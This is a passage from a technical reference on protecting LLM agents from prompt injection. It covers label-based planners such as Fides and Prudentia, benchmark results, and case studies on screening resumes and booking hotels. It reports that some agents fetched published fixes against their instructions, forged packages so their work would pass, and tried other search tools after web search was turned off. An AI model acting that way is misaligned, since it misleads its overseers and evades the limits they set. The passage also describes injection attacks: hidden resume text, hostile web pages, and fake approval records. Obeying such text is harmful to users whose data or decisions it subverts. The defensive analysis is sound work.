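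An attacker who can only influence a choice from a short list can't deliver an instruction, but may still be able to get a harmful option selected. Costa and colleagues suggest a list that offers scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. A hostile email could get the quarantined model to choose forwarding, so the safety of a list depends on what its options do as well as how many there are.

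The attacker can also influence the event, because its date, time and participants come from the emails. If the calendar emails an invitation to each participant, the planner needs to apply the permitted-flow policy too. The user may be the only permitted reader of details drawn from three emails by different senders, in which case the agent could not invite anyone. The agent could avoid this by extracting the details only from the email that requested the meeting.

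### Why Fides does not enforce noninterference

Fides controls the data that a tool call carries, but not everything that led the model to make the call. Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the combined effect of the tool calls that the agent actually made. Explicit secrecy requires that

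g(d₁) and g(d₂) look the same to an outsider.

In other words, running the same calls on different secrets must have the same visible effect. The definition does not cover the possibility that different secrets could have led the agent to make different calls.

Suppose an agent has stored eight public web addresses in variables. It reads a client's confidential offer and then opens one of the addresses. Each address keeps the public label of the page it came from, so the permitted-flow policy allows the request. If one person runs all eight sites, that person can learn something about the offer from which address the agent opens, as in ChatGPT's normal browsing.

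If the planner also applies the trusted-action policy to page requests, an injection cannot steer these choices, because reading the hostile text would disable the requests. The agent's ordinary choices could still reveal something, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider who sees the order of the tool calls may learn a limited amount. Their model also excludes timing and network packet sizes, so Fides does not address the kind of traffic analysis that *Whisper Leak* describes.

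Noninterference would cover the choice and order of calls, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive. Once a tool call might have read a secret, it would in effect forbid any later action that an outsider can see. The briefing agent already works under roughly that rule and loses little. An agent meant to answer email would be useless under it, since it could not reply after reading a private message. Costa and colleagues instead use explicit secrecy, an established compromise that TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for Android phones, also adopted.

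### The AgentDojo test

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office software, travel booking, a bank and Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker tries to control the agent through text it reads. The tests used a strong standard attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. Most tests ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old.

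The simple agent in this test puts everything it reads into one conversation. With no policies, it carried out 152 injections. Fides carried out 21 without them, mostly because its model could still inspect hostile text and act on it. With the policies on, neither agent carried out any.

Costa and colleagues corrected these figures by hand. AgentDojo's own scoring had recorded 20 successful injections against the simple agent with policies and three against Fides. They found that some of these were calls the policies had blocked, while others were actions the policies allow. In a third group, the injection had altered the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking anything, so a false briefing would not count as a successful attack.

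The zero result also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo injection targeted it, so they knew where every attack would arrive. A company would have to label its data without knowing this.

The next table shows the percentage of user tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last column gives the percentage of tasks that one fixed series of tool calls can complete whatever the untrusted text contains, with help from the quarantined model if necessary.

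| Application | Simple agent, no policies | Simple agent, policies on | Fides, policies on | Tasks with a fixed series of calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 95.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 90.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 57.1 |

A planner that made no mistakes should complete every task in the last column without exposing itself to untrusted text. In office work and travel, Fides fell far short because GPT-4o confused variable names, made unnecessary calls or failed to use the quarantined model. It came much closer in banking and Slack, where the policies account for most of the remaining loss. For instance, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action policy is designed to prevent.

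With a better model, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, Fides completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, up from 41. Its average lead over the simple agent with policies grew from 8 percentage points to 16. The tested version of Fides did not restrict the quarantined model to yes-or-no answers, because few tasks needed this. The results therefore do not show how reliably the meeting example would work.

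### How close this comes to a strict one-way rule

Of the agents in this test, the simple agent with policies comes closest to following a strict one-way rule. After it reads untrusted text, it loses its consequential tools and often can only read more and answer the user. Its results give a rough idea of how much such a rule would limit what an agent can do.

The comparison is imperfect because this agent keeps some freedom that a strict rule would remove. It can act on the outside world before reading anything untrusted, and it can send private data at the user's request. After reading untrusted content, it can still use some tools if the recipients are already allowed to read the data. This is why the policies did not reduce its travel score. A strict rule allows more in one respect, since the agent may always save a draft to a local sink, but AgentDojo gives no credit for a draft when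 the task was to send a message.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer figure. Its basic agent has no labels and must ask a person before every consequential action. Using GPT-5, this agent finished 35.1 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without asking, so those tasks needed no consequential action.

### Results with newer models

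Kolluri and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the Fides team, built a successor called Prudentia. Fides does not show the model its policies, so a blocked call is often the model's first indication of them. Prudentia shows the model which policy applies to each tool and requires it to write a short plan before revealing any untrusted text to itself.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The table shows the results with GPT-5.

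| Agent | Tasks finished without asking | Tasks finished with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The last column covers only the tasks that each agent finished, averaged over five runs of the benchmark. Prudentia finished about as many tasks on its own as the basic agent did with a person approving its actions. This is strong evidence that much of the usefulness lost under a one-way rule can be recovered. But the benefit depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia finished 42.5 per cent of tasks without asking, compared with 50.3 per cent for Fides. It also cost about four to ten times as much to run as the basic agent with labels, though still only four to six cents per task.

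No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals each agent would have needed and assumed that a person would grant the harmless ones and refuse the rest. Approval fatigue makes this assumption doubtful. Asking for fewer approvals should help, but each endorsement covers more. If the owner endorses an email without noticing a hidden instruction, the agent treats the whole email as trusted and may act on it several times.

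Prudentia did even better on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents that uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals, while 15 to 61 per cent of attacks diverted the basic agent, depending on the model and site. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without reading any untrusted text.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested four more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. In their system, ELBA, the model writes small Haskell programs, and an existing library tracks the labels. When the agent reads untrusted data, its privileges fall to those of the data's source, much as the simple agent loses its tools. The models completed 14 to 18 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 to 10 with them, so this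 kind of rule still reduces the number of tasks that better models complete.

All four models resisted every one of AgentDojo's standard attacks, even without policies. Zhou and colleagues then simulated the worst case by forcing parts of the agent that read an injection to follow it. Up to 42 per cent of the injections succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The case for labels therefore rests on attacks that models fail to resist, and these still exist. Zhou and colleagues point out that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

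### Paraphrase, influence and memory

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that systems such as Fides do not adequately track three ways in which untrusted text can affect an agent. They give an example of each:

- **Paraphrase.** A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its report, but in different words.
- **Influence on decisions.** A search result tells an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before it runs any code. The agent calls a different tool as a result, although the injected text need not appear in what it sends.
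- **Memory.** An agent saves a confidential financial forecast in one session and uses it in a report several days later. By then the link to the original document has disappeared.

Cai and colleagues propose an auditing tool, NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's logs after the agent has finished. It searches each outgoing action for phrases or meanings that match an untrusted source. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action without that source. When data passes through memory, NeuroTaint saves a record of its origin with it and restores that record in the later session.

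A comparison of NeuroTaint with a version of Fides used 400 scenarios, and untrusted text influenced an action in 200 of them. NeuroTaint missed 13 of those 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms. The version of Fides missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms.

This comparison measures how well each system explains what happened, not how much protection it provides. Cai and colleagues used Fides as a detector that flags a path from a source to a sink, whereas the real planner blocks actions as the agent works. In the paraphrase example, they acknowledge that Fides flags the path but object that it would also flag a harmless research report. Such a false alarm makes the agent somewhat less useful but leaks nothing, because the label stays on the output however the model rewords it.

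Their second example is also weaker against the full planner. If the submission tool falls under the trusted-action policy, Fides would refuse the call because the model chose it after reading an untrusted page. The test may also have put Fides at a disadvantage. In four of the 20 agent frameworks tested, the Fides detector flagged nothing, harmful or harmless. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses, which suggests a problem with how the detector was connected to them rather than with labels in general.

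The criticism about memory is sound. Costa and colleagues' mathematical model assigns labels to stored data, but a real system has to save those labels when a session ends. NeuroTaint can detect a leak through memory, but only after it has happened.

### Labels that survive a session

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe a planner that stores labels with data and enforces them later. In their example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday, and the invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

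SPA's model sees only a description of the stored invoice, such as its data type and the request that produced it, and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A separate program then traces each label through the plan, including the invoice's untrusted label. If the payment tool requires a trusted account number, SPA rejects the plan before any money moves, because this account number comes from the untrusted invoice.

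Labeling each stored item separately is more precise than giving the briefing agent one public and one private memory file. A single confidential note does not force every later session to work offline, and the agent can still use harmless notes when it searches the web.

SPA is also stricter than Fides about decisions. If a plan creates a calendar event only when an email requests a meeting, SPA gives both possible outcomes the email's untrusted label. A calendar that requires trusted input would then reject the event, even if the user had supplied all its details. Fides can allow it because the email contributed only a yes or no. SPA's strictness also prevents leaks that explicit secrecy permits, since a decision based on a secret cannot lead to an action that outsiders are allowed to see.

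Girrens and Wang measured the downside with gpt-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. They used AgentDojo and their own version, which splits each task into two to five successive requests.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed without label checks | With label checks | Attacks that succeeded without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Version with successive requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

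The checks reduced the number of completed tasks by more than two-fifths, usually because a plan passed data from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted input. The security benefit is harder to judge, since almost no attacks succeeded even without the checks. When Girrens and Wang removed the label checks and let later planners read the stored text directly, the attack success rate rose only to 0.6 per cent. They acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory.

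### From research to products

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes early implementations of this approach. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for it that users must switch on. Developers can also add label tracking, variables and a quarantined model to agents they build with Microsoft Agent Framework.

One of Microsoft's examples is an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants. A stranger posts a request on a public GitHub project, asking for information from a company's private project. An employee's agent handles the request, reads the private project and publishes the answer as a comment. With labels, the agent's conversation is labeled both untrusted and private, and the policy stops the agent from posting to a public page. The agent can still work without interruption if it handles only public projects or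 only private ones.

In the second example, which involves no attacker, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet allowed to see them, has written to ask about them. After the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it cannot send Marco an answer without permission. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have replied to him on its own. A ban on all outgoing mail would block the reply in both cases.

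Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel is looser than applying both of Fides's policies, because it allows the message if either the conversation is trusted or every member of the channel may already read the content. If neither is true, it prompts the user with the names of the people who would gain access. This gives the user something specific to check, unlike a prompt that shows only a long command.

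The labels are coarse. GitHub's tool server marks everything from a public project as untrusted and everything from a private project as trusted. But a private project can easily contain text from outside, such as a customer's bug report that an employee pasted in. An injection in that report would carry a trusted label, so the trusted-action policy would not stop it.

Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels for tools that supply none. Someone has to write a labelling rule and choose or write a policy for each tool. Microsoft also suggests inferring safe defaults from the descriptions that many tools provide. For example, a tool that only reads from the open web could run without approval if everything sent to it is public, which would stop an agent from putting private text in a search query. A tool that can delete data might always require approval.

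These checks cover only the tools that the planner controls and has labels for. Copilot CLI does not yet cover all its tools. Even with full coverage, a file may lose its label when a program outside the labeling system, such as the owner's file-sync program, handles it.

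## Ten agent applications tested against a local-only output rule

Labels help when an agent has to send something. Many agents only have to inform their user, and for them a simpler rule may be enough, that all output goes to a local file or screen. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes ten agent applications in enough detail to test whether this rule would be enough for each.

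They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and recommend building agents for one job each. Once such an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The paper gives six ways to arrange this:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
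- **Plan then execute.** The model fixes its series of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model with no tools reads each document and answers in a restricted format. Another program combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM.** A quarantined model reads untrusted text, as in Fides.
- **Code then execute.** The model writes a program that calls the tools and quarantined models.
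- **Context minimisation.** The system removes the user's words before the model writes its answer, so instructions hidden in them cannot shape it.

Design patterns such as plan-then-execute limit what untrusted text can make an agent do, while a local-only rule restricts where the output can go. If a user asks a plan-then-execute assistant to email today's schedule to the boss, an injection in a calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can rewrite the message. Under a local-only rule, the assistant would save a draft instead of sending the email.

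### Which jobs can end locally

The second column below summarises the safer designs in the paper. The other columns are this reference's own analysis. An application passes if its user can get the main result from a local file or screen, using data collected beforehand. The last column assumes that the application follows both the paper's design and the local-only rule.

| Application | Safer design in the paper | Can the job end locally? | What the user loses | What a poisoned input can still do |
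|---|---|---|---|---|
| File assistant | A separate model reads each file and returns only yes, no or a category | Partly | Online lookups, such as identifying a song | Get a file put in the wrong folder |
| Database agent | The model writes analysis code but never reads the data, and the code runs in a sandbox | Yes | Updates to the database | Make a figure or chart wrong |
| Email and calendar assistant | A plan fixed before the agent reads any mail, or a quarantined model | Partly | Sending replies and invitations | Falsify a summary, or hide data in a draft |
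| Customer service chatbot | A list of permitted requests, and context minimisation | Partly | Returns, cancellations and delivery appointments | Bring up the wrong answer |
| Booking assistant | A fixed plan, with a quarantined model to rate each offer | No | The booking itself | Get a worse offer recommended |
| Product recommender | A separate model sorts each review into fixed categories | Yes | Current prices and stock | Distort the rating of the reviewed product |
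| Resume screening | A separate model turns each resume into fixed fields or a score | Yes | Online checks of candidates' claims | Raise the sender's own rank |
| Medication leaflet chatbot | The system shows the relevant passages of the leaflet | Yes | Changes since the last update | Keep a warning out of the answer |
| Medical diagnosis chatbot | The model passes on symptoms in a fixed format, without the patient's own words | Partly | A remote doctor's opinion | Misstate the symptoms |
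| Software engineering agent | A quarantined model reduces outside documentation to a strict list of functions | Partly | Installing packages and publishing code | Steer the project towards unsafe code |

Four of the ten applications pass, five partly pass and one fails. The four that pass all give someone information to act on. These counts don't estimate how many real agents could follow the rule, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues chose the applications to illustrate their patterns.

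For the customer service chatbot, it is unclear whose screen counts as local. If it runs on a shop's website, its answers leave the company's network and appear on the customer's computer. A local-only rule also protects data only if the reader is entitled to see it. The database agent's user might ask for salaries they have no right to see, and the rule would not stop the agent from displaying them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more access than its user has.

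The file assistant can cause a leak without contacting a server. According to the paper, a hijacked assistant with permission only to find and move files could copy sensitive ones to a public network drive. A safer design would have the assistant save a list of proposed moves and a separate program reject any move outside the chosen folders.

### Resume screening

Suppose the owner of the small firm advertises a job and receives 200 resumes. An agent with a local model reads them from a folder and displays a ranking. The applicants' addresses and work histories can all stay on her laptop. But an applicant can hide instructions in white text on a white page, and the agent will read them.

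If one model reads all the resumes together, a single applicant can corrupt the whole ranking with hidden text. The text might tell the model to put this applicant first and ignore everyone who has worked for a certain company. The map-reduce design prevents the second effect, the exclusion of other applicants. A model writes the ranking criteria, and then a separate copy reads each resume and fills in fields such as years of experience. Ordinary code scores and sorts the applicants.

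Let rᵢ be resume i. Its score is

sᵢ = f(rᵢ),

where f is the same procedure for every resume. Since sᵢ depends on no other resume, changing one resume cannot alter anyone else's score or the order of any two other candidates. This is a form of noninterference between applicants. It does not stop applicants from influencing their own scores.

In the following example, the owner wants a shortlist of three and ranks candidates only by experience. Candidate E has two years of experience, but hidden text makes the model report 30.

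| Candidate | Real years | Reported years | Correct rank | Corrupted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 30 | 5 | 1 |

E takes first place and C drops off the shortlist. In general, m dishonest resumes can displace at most m honest candidates. The owner can correct this by checking the original resumes from the top of the list and rejecting any that don't match their reported fields, until she has three. She would read four resumes and end up with A, B and C. For a shortlist of K, she has to read at most K + m. This would not work if one model had read all the resumes together, because E's instructions could have moved C to the bottom of the list, where the owner would not look.

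E could have got the same result by openly claiming 30 years of experience, so the design reduces the attack to something close to ordinary lying. The owner would need references to catch an open lie, and she has to compare the page with the text the model read to catch a hidden one. The program could display the page and that text side by side.

She may also want to know why A ranked above B. A model that reads both resumes to explain the ranking is again open to injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model write a sentence with blanks before it sees any resumes, such as one stating how many more years of experience the best candidate has. Quarantined models then extract the numbers, and a program fills in the blanks. The numbers can still be false, but an applicant cannot add a sentence to the explanation.

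### Booking a hotel

Reserving a hotel room requires sending the hotel private data, namely the guest's name and dates. The hotel's web page may be hostile. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give examples of hotel descriptions containing instructions for an agent to always choose that hotel, take the expensive suite, or copy the user's data into the comments field of the booking form. A calendar invitation from a stranger can also contain hidden instructions.

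In their design, the agent sees when the user is free but not the descriptions of calendar events. It makes its plan from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model rates each hotel. The agent then sends the booking, which a local-only rule would forbid. Under that rule, the owner could still get help with most of the work:

1. She chooses a city and a range of dates, and a program downloads the hotel offers. The booking site learns her choices but receives nothing from her calendar.
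2. The agent, now offline, compares the offers with her calendar and budget and saves a completed booking request.
3. She reads the request and either books the room herself or tells a release program to send it.

The request format limits how much a hijacked agent could leak in the last step. With 20 hotels, 4 room types, 30 arrival dates and 7 lengths of stay, there are 16,800 possible requests, so the agent's choice can carry at most about 14 bits (log₂ 16,800). If the owner sets the dates herself, 80 requests remain and the limit falls to 6.3 bits. A 500-character comments field could carry 3,000 bits at 6 bits per character, enough for eleven 256-bit keys. The release program should take her name and card number from its own records and leave the comments field blank unless she writes something there herself, such as a request for late check-in.

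The program can also enforce a maximum price, but a bad hotel below that price would still pass. By the time the owner reads the request, the room may be gone or cost more, and the offline agent cannot check. This delay is a small inconvenience for a planned trip, but it would make an agent useless for rebooking a cancelled flight while she sleeps.

### How much work survives without a network

The most direct evidence comes from *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six coding agents, all using the same model, with the network open and then closed. The agents had to repair a project's list of outside packages in one task and a summary of automated test results in the other. The researchers planted material in both projects that could send data to an attacker when the agent installed packages or ran tests, as the tasks required. Each agent tried each task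 ten times in each network setting.

| Checks | Network open | Network closed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.1% | 0.8% |
| All task requirements met | 600 of 660 | 438 of 660 |
| Local code requirements met | 437 of 480 | 436 of 480 |
| Other requirements met | 163 of 180 | 2 of 180 |

The share of requirements met fell from 90.9 to 66.4 per cent. Almost all of this loss came from steps that needed the network, such as downloading a package. The agents wrote local code as well as before. The size of the drop therefore depends on how many network steps the tasks included.

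In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 more varied tasks. They limited connections to 205 sites, made system files read-only and removed administrator rights. Seven tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent. Removing administrator rights alone had reduced it to 66.9 per cent, so the remaining restrictions, including the network list, lowered it by only another 1.8 percentage points. But a list of 205 sites is much looser than a closed network, and an agent could send data out through any of those sites.

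The restrictions also made the agents more expensive to run. Nobody had told them about the limits, and those that hit the network block did so 10.5 times on average. In two tasks the researchers studied closely, the median cost roughly tripled, mostly because the agent built its own substitutes for things it could not download. Telling an agent at the start that it has no network access might avoid some of this cost.

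*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of looking things up by testing eight models on 500 programming tasks with and without web search, blocking pages that would reveal the answers. Search raised the average scores of seven models by less than three points each and slightly lowered the eighth's. It helped most with specialised scientific software. When the researchers prompted OpenAI's Codex to search more, its score rose from 48.5 to 56.7, so agents may not be using search well yet.

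Research problems show a similar pattern. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) tested the model Qwen3.8-Max on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. A second model judged that it had solved five of them whether or not it had web access. With web access, it made substantial partial progress on 68 problems, up from 59 offline. But it also reached 68 offline in a different agent program, so the choice of program mattered as much as web access.

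An agent that can search may not need to operate websites. *EverydayBench* (2026) reports that Codex passed 32 per cent of 25 everyday tasks whether it could only search or could also control a browser. This result supports using the cached search in Lockdown Mode rather than a fully open browser, though 25 tasks are too few to detect a small difference.

Some comparisons exaggerate the value of a network because the answers to the test are online. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) audited 439 programming attempts and found that agents had fetched the published fix in 312 of them. Among scored attempts, 96 per cent of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71 per cent of those that never used the network. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave three strong models internet access and found apparent cheating in 20 to 36 per cent of tasks, even though the instructions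 forbade it. Finding an existing fix is useful in real programming work, but these benchmarks overstate how often one exists because they consist of problems that someone has already solved.

Blocking network access can also encourage a different kind of cheating. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes agents that could not download a package and forged one instead. Their work passed in their own sandbox but failed in a clean one, so a user should test an offline agent's code in an environment the agent could not change.

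The loss is larger for office work, as the AgentDojo results showed, because many of those tasks end with a message, a payment or a booking. None of these studies covers resume screening, medication leaflets or the other jobs in the table that need no outward action.

### Public research first, private data second

Separating public searches from private lookups protects the private data only if the searches finish first and web access is then turned off. OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* recommends staging work in this order.

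The guide's example is an agent that assesses potential customers. It reads a customer record and then searches the web for the customer's company. An instruction on a hostile page makes the agent include the record in its next search, which leaks the record. If the agent had finished searching before it opened any records, it would have had no record to send when it read the instruction. The page's text can still pass into the second stage, where the agent reads the record, and distort the assessment.

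Someone has to choose the search terms before the private stage begins. If a program copies company names from the customer database, the searches reveal whom the firm is pursuing. The program could hide this by researching every company in an industry, but that takes more searches. The agent may also need another fact during the private stage. It can save a question for the owner, who has to check it before it goes to the web because sending it would release information.

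Staging would suit the package-repair task. A program could download the packages in a sandbox that contains no secrets, so hostile code that ran during installation would have nothing worth stealing. The agent could then work on the private code offline. The downloads would still show the package site's operator which packages the project uses. Zhu and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but their results suggest that it would recover most of the lost work, since the agents' local coding got only slightly worse.

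The network has to be closed for every tool in the second stage. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a version of Codex in which turning off web search left another search tool available through its apps. The researchers found attempts to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs. A block outside the agent's sandbox is safer than a setting inside it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) makes the same point about proxy settings, which a model can see and remove.

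Data can also leak through private sources, as it can through untrusted apps in Lockdown Mode, so the second stage should use local files, or servers that the owner's firm runs or has audited.

### Who should release the output

A person, a fixed program or a second model can perform the release step, and they tend to make different mistakes.

| Releaser | What it checks well | What it can miss |
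|---|---|---|
| Person | Whether a message makes sense and is what they wanted | Invisible characters, plausible lies, and details in long texts |
| Fixed program | Recipients, formats, prices and invisible characters | A false statement or paraphrased secret in a permitted format |
| Second model | Unusual requests in large amounts of text | Manipulation that reads like normal business, and instructions aimed at the model itself |

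**A person** may be tired or hurried, as research on approval fatigue suggests, but even a careful reader cannot see everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked email assistant could encode private data in characters that do not appear on screen. The approval request may also be misleading. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on three coding agents that asked their users before accepting a change to a project. The attacker planted fake records of earlier checks, which the agents treated as real, so the explanation they showed the user made a malicious change look safe.

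A user who inspected the change outside the agent could have caught this. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates the same weakness with an approver who relies on the agent's own text whenever the approval request includes any. The release program should build the request from the data it is about to send, and show the real recipient and the complete message.

**A fixed program** is strongest where the permitted output is narrow, as with the booking request. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that a fixed policy stopped all exfiltration and unauthorised changes in its tests. False content could still appear in permitted places, such as an untrue report or an email with a phishing link, and stricter checks on the form of each action could not prevent it.

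The success rate of these attacks fell from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent when human review was added for actions influenced by untrusted data. This required 0.57 reviews per harmless task. These figures come from a modelled reviewer whose fatigue is an adjustable setting, so real people may do worse.

**A second model** can review an agent's permission requests without fatigue, but it is vulnerable to the same kinds of attack as the first. Zhu and colleagues used one to review requests from their six coding agents on two other tasks. Attacks succeeded 29.2 per cent of the time with the reviewer and 95.6 per cent without it. The reviewer also reduced the share of task requirements met from 95.4 to 77.1 per cent. With the reviewer, attack success rates ranged from zero for one agent to 81.7 per cent for another. The same model reviewed all six, so the difference probably reflects which actions each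 agent submitted for approval.

Injection detectors have trouble with ordinary-looking text. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested them on pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause. In each pair, the hostile email claimed an authority that the user had not granted. One detector, Prompt Guard 2, would rate a random hostile email as more suspicious than a random harmless one only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. To recognise the false claim, a reviewer has to know what the user authorised.

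A fixed program, a second model and a human reviewer can work together if each does what it is good at. Suppose the email assistant has drafted a reply to one of the owner's suppliers. The program removes invisible characters and links, and confirms that the only recipient is the supplier she chose to answer. The second model marks any statement that does not appear in the supplier's email or in the files she selected for the reply, but it cannot send the draft. She then reads the whole message as plain text, including the unmarked parts, and decides whether to send it.
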